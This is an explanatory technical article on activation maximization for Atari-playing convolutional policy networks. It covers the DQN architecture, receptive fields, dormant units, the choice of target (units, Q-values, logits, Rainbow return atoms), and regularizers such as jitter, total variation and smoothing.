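# Activation maximization of convolutional policy networks trained on Atari games

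## The networks, their input and the idea of optimizing an image

Activation maximization is a method for studying what a trained neural network has learned. A researcher picks one part of the network, keeps the weights fixed, and searches for the input that makes this part respond as strongly as possible. The part is often a single unit, or neuron, which is one number that the network computes on the way from input to output. Researchers developed the method largely on networks trained on photographs and other natural images, where the synthesized input (the image that the search produces) can resemble fur or an animal's face. For a network that plays Atari video games, the search produces a synthetic piece of game screen, which serves the same purpose of showing what the unit responds to.

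Training gives little help in working out what a unit in a game-playing network responds to. An image classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled, so at least its outputs have names. A network that learns Seaquest, a game about a submarine, receives only pixels and points, and neither identifies the submarine as an object. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) nevertheless reports a unit in a Seaquest network that responds to submarines. The researchers noticed it by watching the network's activity while it played, which is slow when there are thousands of units. Activation maximization offers a way to investigate any unit directly.

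The networks learn by reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, acts in an environment and occasionally receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward. In an Atari game, the actions are joystick moves and button presses, and the reward comes from the score. A policy is a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Some networks compute a policy directly by giving each action a score (an action logit) and converting the scores into probabilities. Others compute a Q-value for each action, which is an estimate of the future reward that follows from taking that action now, with later reward discounted so that it counts for less. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, except when it acts at random to explore. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a convolutional network that estimates Q-values from recent game frames.

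### From the screen to an action

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published the standard network in 2015, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. It enlarged the design in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which had two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters followed by 256 hidden units. The 2015 version came to be used well beyond Q-learning. A comparison by Such and colleagues covered agents from seven learning algorithms, some of them evolutionary, and all seven share its convolutional layers. The agents differ in the layers after these. Rainbow, an improved DQN, has many outputs because it predicts a distribution over future reward, and two of the policy-based agents have an extra output that estimates the value of the current situation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still uses the same network as its Atari example.

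A frame leaves the Atari emulator as a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Preprocessing turns it gray, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the three frames before it. The network receives this frame stack as a single input of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The stack is there because one frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. (For activation maximization the four frames are a complication, since the search has to fill in all of them.)

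The 84 by 84 input size is a convention that the games don't require. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, trace it to the hardware of 2013. The DQN researchers cropped to a square because their graphics-card code for convolution expected one, and later work kept the size without testing it. If the whole screen is scaled to this square, each pixel combines about 2.5 rows and 1.9 columns of the original, and small objects lose the most detail. On Procgen, another set of games, Trumpp and colleagues found that agents gained most from higher resolution when they had to make out small or distant objects. The low resolution also matters for interpreting synthesized inputs, because even a perfect image of what an Atari unit responds to would be a coarse gray shape a few pixels across.

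The stack then passes through three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies small blocks of weights, called filters, at regularly spaced positions. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The distance between neighboring positions is the stride. All the units that share one filter form a channel, and their outputs, laid out by position, form a map. A filter in the first layer covers 8 by 8 pixels in each of the four frames, so it has 256 weights.

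Without padding, a filter of width k and stride s turns a map of width n into one of width (n − k)/s + 1. The maps are therefore (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 wide after the first layer, (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9 after the second, and (9 − 3)/1 + 1 = 7 after the third. *Analytically Tractable Bayesian Deep Q-Learning* (2021) lists the same 20 by 20 and 9 by 9 maps in its layer table for a network with fewer filters, and the textbook's code passes a 7 by 7 map with 64 channels to the next stage.

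| Stage | Filter | Stride | Output | Numbers in output | Pixels across that can affect one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame stack | – | – | 4 frames of 84 × 84 | 28,224 | – |
| First convolutional layer | 8 × 8 | 4 | 32 channels of 20 × 20 | 12,800 | 8 |
| Second convolutional layer | 4 × 4 | 2 | 64 channels of 9 × 9 | 5,184 | 20 |
| Third convolutional layer | 3 × 3 | 1 | 64 channels of 7 × 7 | 3,136 | 36 |
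| Fully connected layer | – | – | 512 units | 512 | 84 |
| Output layer | – | – | one unit per action | 6 in a six-action game | 84 |

The fully connected layer contains about 95 percent of the network's weights in a six-action game. Each of its 512 units has a separate weight for each of its 3,136 inputs, which makes about 1.6 million weights. A channel in a convolutional layer applies one filter everywhere, so its units respond to the same pattern in different places. A unit in the fully connected layer, however, can weigh a pattern in the lower left corner differently from the same pattern at the top. In a game where an enemy's position decides the right move, one would expect trained units to respond differently depending on where a pattern appears.

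### How much of the screen reaches a unit

The last column of the table gives the width of each unit's receptive field, the part of the input that can influence it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a rule for working it out backwards. If a unit depends on $r_l$ neighbouring positions in layer $l$, and that layer has filter width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, then the number of positions in the layer below is

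$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l).$$

Along each axis, a single unit of the third layer (r = 1) depends on 1 × 1 + (3 − 1) = 3 positions of the second layer's map. Those three depend on 2 × 3 + (4 − 2) = 8 positions of the first layer's map, and those eight depend on 4 × 8 + (8 − 4) = 36 pixels. The same calculation gives 20 pixels for a unit of the second layer and 8 for a unit of the first.

Each unit in the last convolutional layer receives information from a window of 36 by 36 pixels, which is 1,296 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame, or about 18 percent. This window corresponds to roughly 90 rows by 69 columns of the original picture. Neighbouring units have windows 8 pixels apart, so a row of seven heavily overlapping windows spans the frame's 84 pixels exactly.

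Even inside the window, pixels do not influence the unit equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre in a roughly Gaussian way, so the effective field covers only a fraction of the theoretical one. This is plausible for the DQN as well, because a pixel in the corner of a third-layer window reaches the unit through a single chain of positions in the layers between, while a pixel near the middle reaches it through sixteen. With only three layers, the number of chains drops in a few steps from the middle to the edge, and the trained weights can override its effect, but other things being equal, pixels near the middle have more influence.

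The narrow view is specific to this small network. Many later agents use the deeper Impala encoder, whose receptive field Trumpp and colleagues put at 141 pixels, more than twice the width of Procgen's 64-pixel frames. In the DQN, a search on one third-layer unit can shape only a block of 36 × 36 × 4 = 5,184 numbers. Pixels outside the block don't affect the unit, so maximizing its activation doesn't require changing them. The result can be a picture of a whole screen only from the fully connected layer onward.

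### Searching for the input

Let a(x) be the response of the chosen part of the network to an input x, with all weights fixed at their trained values. Activation maximization looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

the input at which the response is largest. The usual search starts from an image of random noise. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the rate at which the response changes with each pixel; the search moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the response, and repeats. Training runs the same machinery the other way round, with the images fixed and the weights moving. Since a(x) is a complicated function with many peaks, the search can promise only a local maximum.

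The formula also needs a limit on x. Before the cut-off at zero, a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum w · x plus a constant. Doubling the contrast of a suitable image roughly doubles this sum, so without a limit it has no maximum. If x must have a fixed length ρ, the only solution is x* = ρw/‖w‖, which is the filter itself drawn as an image. For first-layer units, activation maximization therefore adds nothing to looking at the weights. It becomes useful from the second layer on, where the weights connect to other units and can't be viewed as a picture. Later work mostly replaced the fixed length with penalties and random transformations of the image.

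Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the idea to neuroscience experiments of the 1950s, in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat, recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Hubel and Wiesel could only choose from images they had prepared. Searching a dataset for the inputs that excite a unit most (its dataset examples) has the same limit, and the result can be ambiguous. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Atari frames probably make this worse, since much of the screen stays the same from one moment to the next and any object appears against the same few backgrounds.

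In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) searched for an image that maximizes a unit's activation instead of choosing an existing one, and gave the method its name. They used three-layer networks trained without labels, some on images of handwritten digits and others on 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. For third-layer units, the search produced shapes that looked like digits or parts of digits in the networks trained on digits, and gratings and corners in those trained on patches. Nine searches from different random starts mostly arrived at about the same image, which was surprising because the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a third-layer unit has a single dominant peak. They also fed each synthesized pattern back to the network and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for and not the others.

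The method broke down on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, where different starting points led to different images. Erhan and colleagues suspected that it had worked on the digits and smaller patches because those data were simple, and they hoped convolutional networks would handle large inputs better. It is hard to predict how well the method would work for Atari, because a frame stack has about seventy times as many numbers as a 20 by 20 patch, but Atari screens are much plainer than natural images.

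In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied activation maximization to a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. They maximized the score of one class at a time, minus a penalty on the overall intensity of the image, and obtained pictures in which the class was recognizable, often with several aspects of its appearance mixed together. The same paper presents saliency maps, which use one backward pass to show how strongly each pixel of a given image affects the score. A saliency map of an Atari network therefore describes its response to one particular frame, whereas activation maximization describes a unit without needing a frame.

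The images became clearer as researchers found better ways to constrain the optimization. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several penalties and applied them at every layer of a network. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) did the same with other techniques for GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier with many more layers than a DQN. People who call an Atari image disappointing are comparing it with these results.

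The first layer of a vision network nearly always consists of edge detectors, which can be seen by looking at the filters directly. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found one unit that responds to several kinds of curve and another that responds to fur. Optimizing an image for a unit in a later layer produced cats and foxes, but also cars, and a unit later still produced balls from various sports. For output units, which each represent a class, the image often showed fragments of the object instead of the whole. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for the class "bell pepper" with pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. They take this as a hint that the classifier may rely on local features such as shiny green skin, but add that changing pixels one at a time makes a coherent whole hard to reach in any case.

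An optimized image can be recognizable and still suggest the wrong description of a unit, even on a network where the method works well. A first search on the fur unit gave an image with eyes and downward curves, and a reasonable viewer would have concluded that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues made the search produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had curves going up. The real photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

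The recognizable pictures required restraints on the search. Without any, Olah and colleagues got noise from the ImageNet classifier too, however carefully they tuned the step size. People also judge by eye whether a picture is recognizable, and Nguyen and colleagues, who set the class images of seven methods side by side, call their own ranking subjective.

A DQN has three convolutional layers, so most of its units are best compared with the edge and texture units in the early and middle layers of GoogLeNet, not with its animal-face units. The comparison is inexact because Atari objects are small. A 36-pixel window can fit a submarine in Seaquest but very little of a photographed dog, and Such and colleagues found their submarine unit in the third layer. They also applied activation maximization to Atari by connecting their collection of trained agents to Lucid, the open-source software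 that implements the techniques of *Feature Visualization*. Only some of the resulting images were readable.

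## What to maximize: filters, hidden units, Q-values or action logits

The choice of a(x), the response to maximize, largely determines what the image can show. In the table, $h_{c,p}$ is the output of the unit in channel c at position p, N is the number of positions in the channel's map, and $f_k$ is the output of unit k in the fully connected layer. The index j runs over the agent's n actions, and i runs over the fixed reward values, or return atoms, to which Rainbow assigns probabilities.

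| Target | Quantity to maximize | What the best input represents |
|---|---|---|
| One convolutional unit | $h_{c,p}(x)$ | The pattern that excites the channel, at one position |
| Whole channel | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_p h_{c,p}(x)$ | An image with that pattern in as many positions as possible |
| Fully connected unit | $f_k(x)$ | An arrangement of patterns across the screen |
| Q-value | $Q_j(x)$ | The situation with the highest predicted reward after action j |
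| Q-value minus the mean | $Q_j(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_m Q_m(x)$ | A situation where action j beats the average action by the most |
| Action logit | $\ell_j(x)$ | The input with the highest score for action j, whatever the other scores |
| Action probability | $\pi_j(x)$ | The input on which the policy is most certain to take action j |
| Return atom | $p_{j,i}(x)$ or its logit | An input that makes reward value i look likely after action j |

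### One unit, a channel or the whole screen

The input that most activates a third-layer unit is a patch that fills its 36-pixel-wide window. Moving that patch by 8 pixels gives the best input for the neighbouring unit in the same channel. Pixels outside the window keep their initial values unless a regularizer changes them.

When the target is the mean over a channel, all 49 units of a third-layer map contribute to the gradient, and each pushes its own window of the image towards the same pattern. The result tends to be a texture that repeats across the image. The repeats also interfere with each other, because a pixel near the middle of the frame lies in as many as 25 windows and may be at the centre of the pattern for one unit and at the edge for another. This overlap favours stripes and grids, which can fit many windows at once, over a single compact object such as a submarine. For a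 channel that responds to submarines, the single-unit objective would therefore probably give the clearer picture.

The difference also matters when comparing a synthesized input with real frames. Such and colleagues built a tool that runs an agent, stores a channel's map for every frame, and sorts the maps by their single largest value. It then cuts out the patch of screen that produced that value. These patches correspond naturally to the single-unit objective, so a texture made by maximizing the channel's mean may look quite unlike them even if both describe the channel correctly. Such and colleagues call the targets of their own convolutional images "neurons" in the captions and "filters" in the main text, so it is somewhat unclear which objective they used.

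A channel can consistently respond most strongly at one place on the screen even though its weights are the same everywhere. In a Rainbow agent trained on Seaquest, Such and colleagues found a first-layer filter that did this, and they suggest that later layers could use it as a landmark. Presumably the location is fixed because the game draws the edges of the screen in the same place in every frame. A synthesized patch for this filter would show the edge but not that the filter could serve as a landmark.

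A fully connected unit weighs each position separately:

$$f_k(x) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c,p} w_{k,c,p}\, h_{c,p}(x)\Big).$$

Suppose the weights on a submarine channel are positive at the lower left and negative at the top. The best input then has a submarine at the lower left and none at the top. Since h can't fall below zero, a unit with a negative weight contributes at most zero, so the search pushes its activation down. This makes blank regions hard to interpret, since they may mean that features there would lower the value being maximized, or that they have no effect on it.

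### Units that are switched off

The max(0, ·) in this formula is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which follows every layer except the output. If z is the weighted sum inside it, the gradient of the unit's output is the gradient of z when z is positive, and zero when z is negative. If the search starts from a noise image where z is negative, the gradient is therefore zero at every pixel, and only the regularizers can change the image.

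One remedy is to start from other random images or from a real frame that activates the unit. Another is to maximize z itself, which usually has a nonzero gradient even when the unit is off, though the gradient can still be zero if all the units that feed into z are off too. The channel mean has this problem less often, because one active unit among the 49 is enough to provide a gradient.

If a unit can be activated, maximizing z gives the same answer as maximizing the unit's output, since the input with the largest positive z also has the largest output. If z is negative for every allowed input, the unit never activates, but the search still returns the image that comes closest to activating it. The sign of z is therefore worth checking at the end of the search.

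Networks trained by reinforcement learning are particularly likely to contain silent units. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed DQN agents through training on Atari games and found that the share of inactive units rose steadily. For a layer of H units, they give unit i the score

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|},$$

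where the averages run over a sample of inputs. The mean score in a layer is 1, and a unit counts as τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. Their first measurements used τ = 0, which picks out units with an output of zero on every input in the sample.

Units in a DQN probably go dormant because the network computes its training targets from its own estimates, which keep changing. Sokar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The share of dormant units fell during training when the labels were fixed, and jumped each time the researchers reshuffled them. Agents that made more gradient updates per game step also had more dormant units, and replacing the ReLU with another activation function helped only mildly. An ImageNet classifier trains on fixed labels, so dormant units are less of a concern when maximizing its units.

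Dormant units mostly stayed dormant, and Sokar and colleagues could remove them during training without affecting the agent's performance. But the score measures a unit's response to the sampled frames, and activation maximization searches far outside them. A unit that is inactive throughout the game may respond strongly to a pattern that never appears in it. The search would find that pattern, and the resulting image could look as convincing as any other even though the unit has no effect on play.

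A researcher can avoid this by first measuring each unit's activity on recorded frames. This check matters most when units are chosen by index. Such and colleagues chose units this way when they showed the first three units of the fully connected layer in Freeway and the first four of the third layer in Seaquest and Pong. If one unit in ten were dormant, a group of four would include at least one dormant unit about 34 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

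### A high Q-value is not a preference

The output layer of a DQN has no ReLU, so its Q-values can be negative and still have a gradient. The difficulty here is the meaning of the number. Much of the reward that a Q-value predicts may come whatever the agent does next. Take two situations and two actions:

| Situation | Q(left) | Q(right) | Mean | Q(left) minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
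| Y | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Maximizing Q(left) yields state X, where the agent has no reason to go left. Maximizing Q(right) would also yield X, so the image doesn't show when to go left. Maximizing Q(left) minus the mean Q-value yields state Y, where going left makes a difference.

Each Q-value is the mean over actions plus a remainder. At every step of gradient ascent, the gradient of Q(left) is therefore the gradient of the mean plus the gradient of the remainder, and the search mainly follows the larger of the two. If the network's predictions vary more between situations than between actions, the images for all the actions should look much alike, and each will show a situation that is promising whichever action is taken. Comparing the images is an easy way to check for this.

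Reinforcement learning has a name for the remainder. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the situation, where the value is the reward to expect if the agent simply follows its policy. A dueling network computes the two in separate streams of layers after the convolutions, one for the value V and one for the advantages A, and combines them as

$$Q_j(x) = V(x) + A_j(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_m A_m(x).$$

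Averaging both sides over the actions leaves V(x) on the right, so in this design V is exactly the mean Q-value, and subtracting the mean from $Q_j$ removes the value stream. Ape-X, one of the agents that Such and colleagues collected, has this structure. It is a DQN variant that gathers experience with many copies of the agent in parallel. In Ape-X, a researcher can maximize V to see which situations get a high value, or maximize an advantage to see what favours one action, and can also study hidden units in either stream. An ordinary DQN has no separate streams, but a researcher can still subtract the mean of its outputs with one line of code.

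Even so, an action can be far above the mean without being the best. If three actions have Q-values of 5, 6 and −5, the first is 3 above the mean, yet the agent takes the second. Subtracting the highest Q-value among the other actions from the target action's Q-value avoids this.

### Logits and probabilities

Policy networks such as A2C and IMPALA, two of the agents in the same collection, turn their action logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

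$$\pi_j(x) = \frac{e^{\ell_j(x)}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m(x)}}.$$

(Maximizing the extra value output of these two networks serves the same purpose as maximizing V in a dueling network.)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so a single logit is an even weaker measure of preference than a single Q-value. With three actions, logits of 5, 5 and 5 give the first action a probability of one third, while logits of 2, −1 and −1 give it 91 percent. Maximizing the first logit would favor the first case, even though the action is less likely there. Training fits the shared level of the Q-values to future reward, but the shared level of the logits need not have any meaning, because a policy is trained through its probabilities, which don't depend on that level.

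Nguyen and colleagues describe a related problem in image classifiers. An image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look similar. Atari games also have similar actions, such as "up" and "up while firing" in Seaquest. These are separate outputs, but an image that raises one logit may well raise the other.

An action's probability also depends on the logits of the other actions, so maximizing it need not raise the action's own logit. If two actions both have a logit of 1, each has a probability of 50 percent. If the second logit falls to −3, the first action's probability rises to 98 percent, although its own logit has not changed. The image may therefore show what makes the other actions unlikely. This is useful for understanding when the agent takes an action, but it can mislead someone who wants to know which features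 contribute to that action's logit.

The probability is also harder to climb. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \pi_j}{\partial x} = \pi_j\Big(\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial x} - \sum_m \pi_m \frac{\partial \ell_m}{\partial x}\Big).$$

With two actions, the gradient of the probability $\pi_j$ equals $\pi_j(1-\pi_j)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. The factor $\pi_j(1-\pi_j)$ is 0.25 when the actions are equally likely, about 0.01 at a probability of 99 percent, and about 0.001 at 99.9 percent. Once the policy is nearly certain, the search almost stops, even if the image could still become much clearer. The search is just as slow when the starting image makes the action very unlikely.

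Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor $\pi_j$ in front of the bracket, so the gradient stays large for an unlikely action, though it still shrinks toward zero as the probability approaches 1. Earlier researchers had found that raw scores gave better pictures of ImageNet classes than probabilities did. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that probabilities did worse because their gradient is badly scaled, not because they depend on the other classes, since the log-probability also depends on those classes and works well in practice.

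### What Rainbow's first output stands for

Rainbow predicts its distribution of future reward with a method called C51. An expected reward of 5 may mean a certain 5 or an even chance of 0 or 10. TensorFlow's tutorial on C51 explains that the method predicts a distribution because an average poorly describes outcomes that fall into two or more clusters.

The network spreads its probability over a fixed list of reward values, the return atoms. In the code that Google Research published for an agent built on the Rainbow network of Dopamine, Google's reinforcement-learning software, the default is 51 atoms spaced evenly from −10 to 10, which puts them 0.4 apart. DI-engine, another open-source library, has the same defaults for its Rainbow. The softmax runs over the 51 atoms of one action at a time, so the rivals of an atom are other amounts of reward for the same action. The Q-value is the average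 of the atoms, weighted by their probabilities:

$$Q_j(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{50} z_i\, p_{j,i}(x), \qquad z_i = -10 + 0.4\,i.$$

Dopamine's Rainbow orders its outputs by action and then by atom. It has 918 outputs in Seaquest, which has 18 actions. The first output corresponds to a return of −10 for the first action, which in the Atari emulator is to do nothing. Such and colleagues maximized the first output of a DQN and of a Rainbow network, both from Dopamine, and correctly note that Rainbow's image in effect maximizes the probability of low reward. The DQN's first output is the Q-value of the same action, so its image maximizes predicted reward, which is nearly the opposite objective.

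The Rainbow target is also odd because it represents a return of −10, which can't occur in Seaquest, where the score never goes down. Training should therefore push this atom's probability towards zero in every situation the agent meets. The atom's logit may still be somewhat higher when the agent is about to die and little reward will follow, which would make "low reward" a fair description, but that depends on how the network generalizes from the atoms around zero.

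Rainbow's Q-value is the better target for a direct comparison with a DQN, but it behaves differently in the search. It is a weighted average of the atoms, so it can't exceed 10, whereas a DQN's output layer doesn't limit its Q-values. Raising the logit of atom i changes Rainbow's Q-value at the rate $p_{j,i}(z_i - Q_j)$, which approaches zero for every atom as the distribution concentrates on the highest one. For their comparison, Such and colleagues also tried minimizing the DQN's Q-values, but neither minimizing nor maximizing them produced readable images.

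## The search procedure and its regularizers

Once a researcher has chosen the target a(x), the search is a short loop. Methods differ mainly in their regularizers, the penalties and transformations that steer the search away from noise. For an Atari network whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the loop is:

1. Fill the frame stack with random noise.
2. Pick a random transformation τ, such as a shift by a pixel or two, and apply it to a copy of the stack.
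3. Run the network on the copy and read off the response a(τ(x)).
4. Backpropagate to get the gradient of this response with respect to every pixel of the original stack.
5. Subtract the gradient of each penalty, multiplied by its weight.
6. Move all the pixels a small step in the resulting direction.
7. Set any pixel below 0 back to 0 and any pixel above 1 back to 1.
8. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the response passes a threshold.

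The loop climbs the objective

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[a(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda_{\mathrm{TV}}\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \lambda_1 \sum_i |x_i - c| - \lambda_2 \sum_i (x_i - c)^2, \qquad 0 \le x_i \le 1.$$

The first term is the average response over random transformations, which the search estimates with one new transformation per round. The other terms are total variation, L1 and L2 penalties, each with its own weight λ, and c is a reference brightness, usually 0. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) places the search without penalties or transformations τ at one end of a spectrum of methods, where it can reach any image and tends to produce high-frequency patterns, which change from one pixel to the next.

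The starting image also affects the result. If the search for a third-layer unit starts from noise, most of the frame stays noisy unless a penalty removes the noise, because most of the frame lies outside the unit's receptive field. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), which synthesizes images to maximize predicted brain activity, reports that starting from black with a little noise separated the content from the background more clearly than starting from gray.

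The right step size depends on the network, since gradients differ in scale. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a step size of 5 for one ImageNet classifier, VGG19, and began with 60 for another, ResNet50. Dividing the gradient by its length removes these differences in scale. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, did this for networks that control simulated robot arms from camera images, and took 20 steps of length 0.1. Together, those steps can move the image a distance of at most 2. If that change is spread evenly over the 12,288 numbers of a 64 by 64 colour image, each number changes by only 0.018, far too little to erase the starting noise. The blur that Dai and colleagues applied in every round must have removed most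 of it. They also overwrote the image with its transformed version each time, so the shifts and blurs accumulated.

### Shifting, rotating and rescaling

Jitter shifts the whole stack by a few random pixels before each forward pass. All four frames need the same shift, or the jitter would look like motion. Jitter suppresses patterns that excite the target only at one alignment with the filters. For a unit that computes a plain weighted sum, averaging the response over shifts of the image is the same as averaging the weights over those shifts, so jitter blurs the gradient. Shifts of up to 2 pixels each way, horizontally and vertically, give 25 equally likely positions. A checkerboard of single pixels then keeps 4 percent of its influence on the search, while smooth vertical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels keep 65 percent.

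Jitter distorts small objects. Suppose a unit responds only to brightness at one pixel. Under this jitter, the best image is a white square of 5 by 5 pixels, because each of the 25 pixels lands on the sensitive spot for one of the shifts. Pong's ball is only a pixel or two across in the shrunken frame, so jitter can make it look several times its real size. Jitter also blurs positions by a couple of pixels, which hardly matters for a convolutional channel but matters more for a fully connected unit or a filter that marks the edge of the screen.

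Rotation and scaling follow the same idea. A Lucid notebook that reproduces diagrams from *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by 1 pixel, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and rescales it by up to about 10 percent. These ranges suit photographs, because cameras tilt and the same animal appears at many distances. But in an Atari game the view never tilts and most objects have a fixed size, although Enduro, a racing game, draws cars larger as they come closer.

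A rotation of 5 degrees moves the edge of a 10-pixel object, such as a submarine, by less than half a pixel, but it leaves the ends of a horizontal line across the whole frame about 7 pixels apart in height. Rescaling by 10 percent moves the borders of the screen by about 4 pixels. The search therefore penalizes long straight features such as the lanes in Freeway, even though the game always draws them in the same place and at the same angle.

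Transformations also lower the activation the search can reach. In the Lucid tutorial, the objective for one GoogLeNet channel was 2,420 after 512 steps without transformations, 1,853 with a jitter of 2 pixels, and 1,196 with larger jitter, rotation and scaling combined. A higher activation therefore doesn't mean a better image. The combined transformations cut the activation by about half, but the resulting pattern still activates the unit after small movements. The reduction is worthwhile only if the unit's real inputs move in those ways.

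### What the penalties charge for a ball

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For one frame,

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \big(|x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|\big).$$

A single white pixel on black differs from its four neighbours by 1 each, so it costs 4. A white block of 10 by 10 pixels has no differences inside it and 40 along its outline, so it costs 40, or 0.4 for each of its pixels. L1 adds up brightness instead, with c = 0:

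| Shape | White pixels | Total variation | Per pixel | L1 | Per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone pixel | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 by 10 block | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 100 | 1 |

Total variation penalizes a single white pixel, about the size of Pong's ball, ten times more per pixel than a 10×10 white block. Suppose each white pixel raises the target's response by 0.1 and λ_TV is 0.05. The single pixel adds 0.1 to the response but incurs a penalty of 0.2, so the search removes it. The block adds 10 and incurs a penalty of 2, so it stays. With an L1 weight of 0.05 instead, the penalties are 0.05 for the pixel and 5 for the block, so both stay. An L1 weight above 0.1 would remove both, because whether a pixel survives L1 depends on how much it adds to the response, regardless of the size of the object it belongs to.

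A network that plays Pong well may give a pixel of the ball far more influence than a pixel of anything else, in which case the ball could still appear in an image made with a total variation penalty. But if the ball is missing from such an image, that is only weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to it.

Total variation also suits Atari frames because they consist largely of flat areas, which add nothing to the penalty, and because it penalizes a sharp edge no more than a gradual one. Baust and colleagues point out that the gradient of the penalty isn't defined where neighbouring pixels are equal, as they are in flat areas. They suggest adding a small constant to a denominator or using a more elaborate solver.

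L2 squares each pixel's distance from c, so it mainly suppresses extreme values. The L1 and L2 penalties are equal for a pure white pixel on black, since 1² = 1, but differ for faint pixels. If brightening a pixel raises the response at a constant rate g, L1 drives the pixel to 0 when g is below λ₁ and to full white when g is above it. Under L2, the pixel settles at a brightness of g/(2λ₂), provided this is below 1. L1 therefore produces a few bright marks on a clean background, while L2 leaves faint brightness wherever the gradient is slightly positive.

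Both penalties depend on the choice of c. The Lucid notebook measures L1 from 0.5, a mid-gray. Black and white pixels then both receive a penalty of 0.5, so adding the ball to a black frame doesn't change the total, and the penalty pulls every pixel towards gray. Measuring from 0 is right for games with a black background, but Pong's court and Freeway's road are gray after preprocessing, and the penalty would darken them. For these games, a better choice of c would be each pixel's median over many recorded frames. Dai and colleagues made a similar change to their saliency maps, where an average of recorded images worked better as a baseline than a black image.

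Weights do not carry over between programs either, because some formulas divide total variation by the number of pixels. For a frame of 7,056 pixels, a weight of 0.5 on the average is equivalent to a weight of about 0.00007 on the sum.

### Smoothing the image or the gradient

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Nguyen and colleagues write it as an operation r on the image in each round,

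$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \eta\, \nabla a(x_t),$$

where η is the step size. This form also allows operations that have no gradient of their own. One blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel reduces a lone white pixel to 16 percent of its brightness and leaves the middle of a 10 by 10 block almost unchanged. The blurs also accumulate, because their variances add up. After 100 rounds with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, whatever the first round drew has gone through the equivalent of a single blur of 5 pixels, which is wide enough to dissolve most Atari sprites. They survive only if the gradient keeps redrawing them.

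The alternative is to blur the gradient instead of the image, so that each update is filtered only once. Baust and colleagues show that blurring the image amounts to penalizing squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which changes the objective. Smoothing the gradient leaves the objective's peaks where they were, because with the usual filters the smoothed gradient is zero for exactly the same images as the original gradient. It does affect which peak the search reaches and how much fine detail the search has added by the time it stops.

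Their own proposal replaces the Gaussian with a filter derived from a different definition of the gradient. A gradient is the direction of fastest increase for a step of given length, so it depends on how one measures length. The ordinary measure treats a checkerboard and a smooth bump of equal energy as equally long steps. Baust and colleagues use a Sobolev inner product, which also counts differences between neighbouring pixels:

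$$\langle v, w\rangle_{H^1} = \langle v, w\rangle + \gamma\,\langle \nabla v, \nabla w\rangle.$$

By this measure a checkerboard is a long step, and the search takes less of it. The update becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,(I - \gamma\Delta)^{-1}\,\nabla a(x_t),$$

where I leaves the image unchanged and Δ, the Laplacian, is the sum of a pixel's four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself. The inverse looks expensive, but it doesn't depend on the image, so a program can compute it once as a small filter and apply it by convolution.

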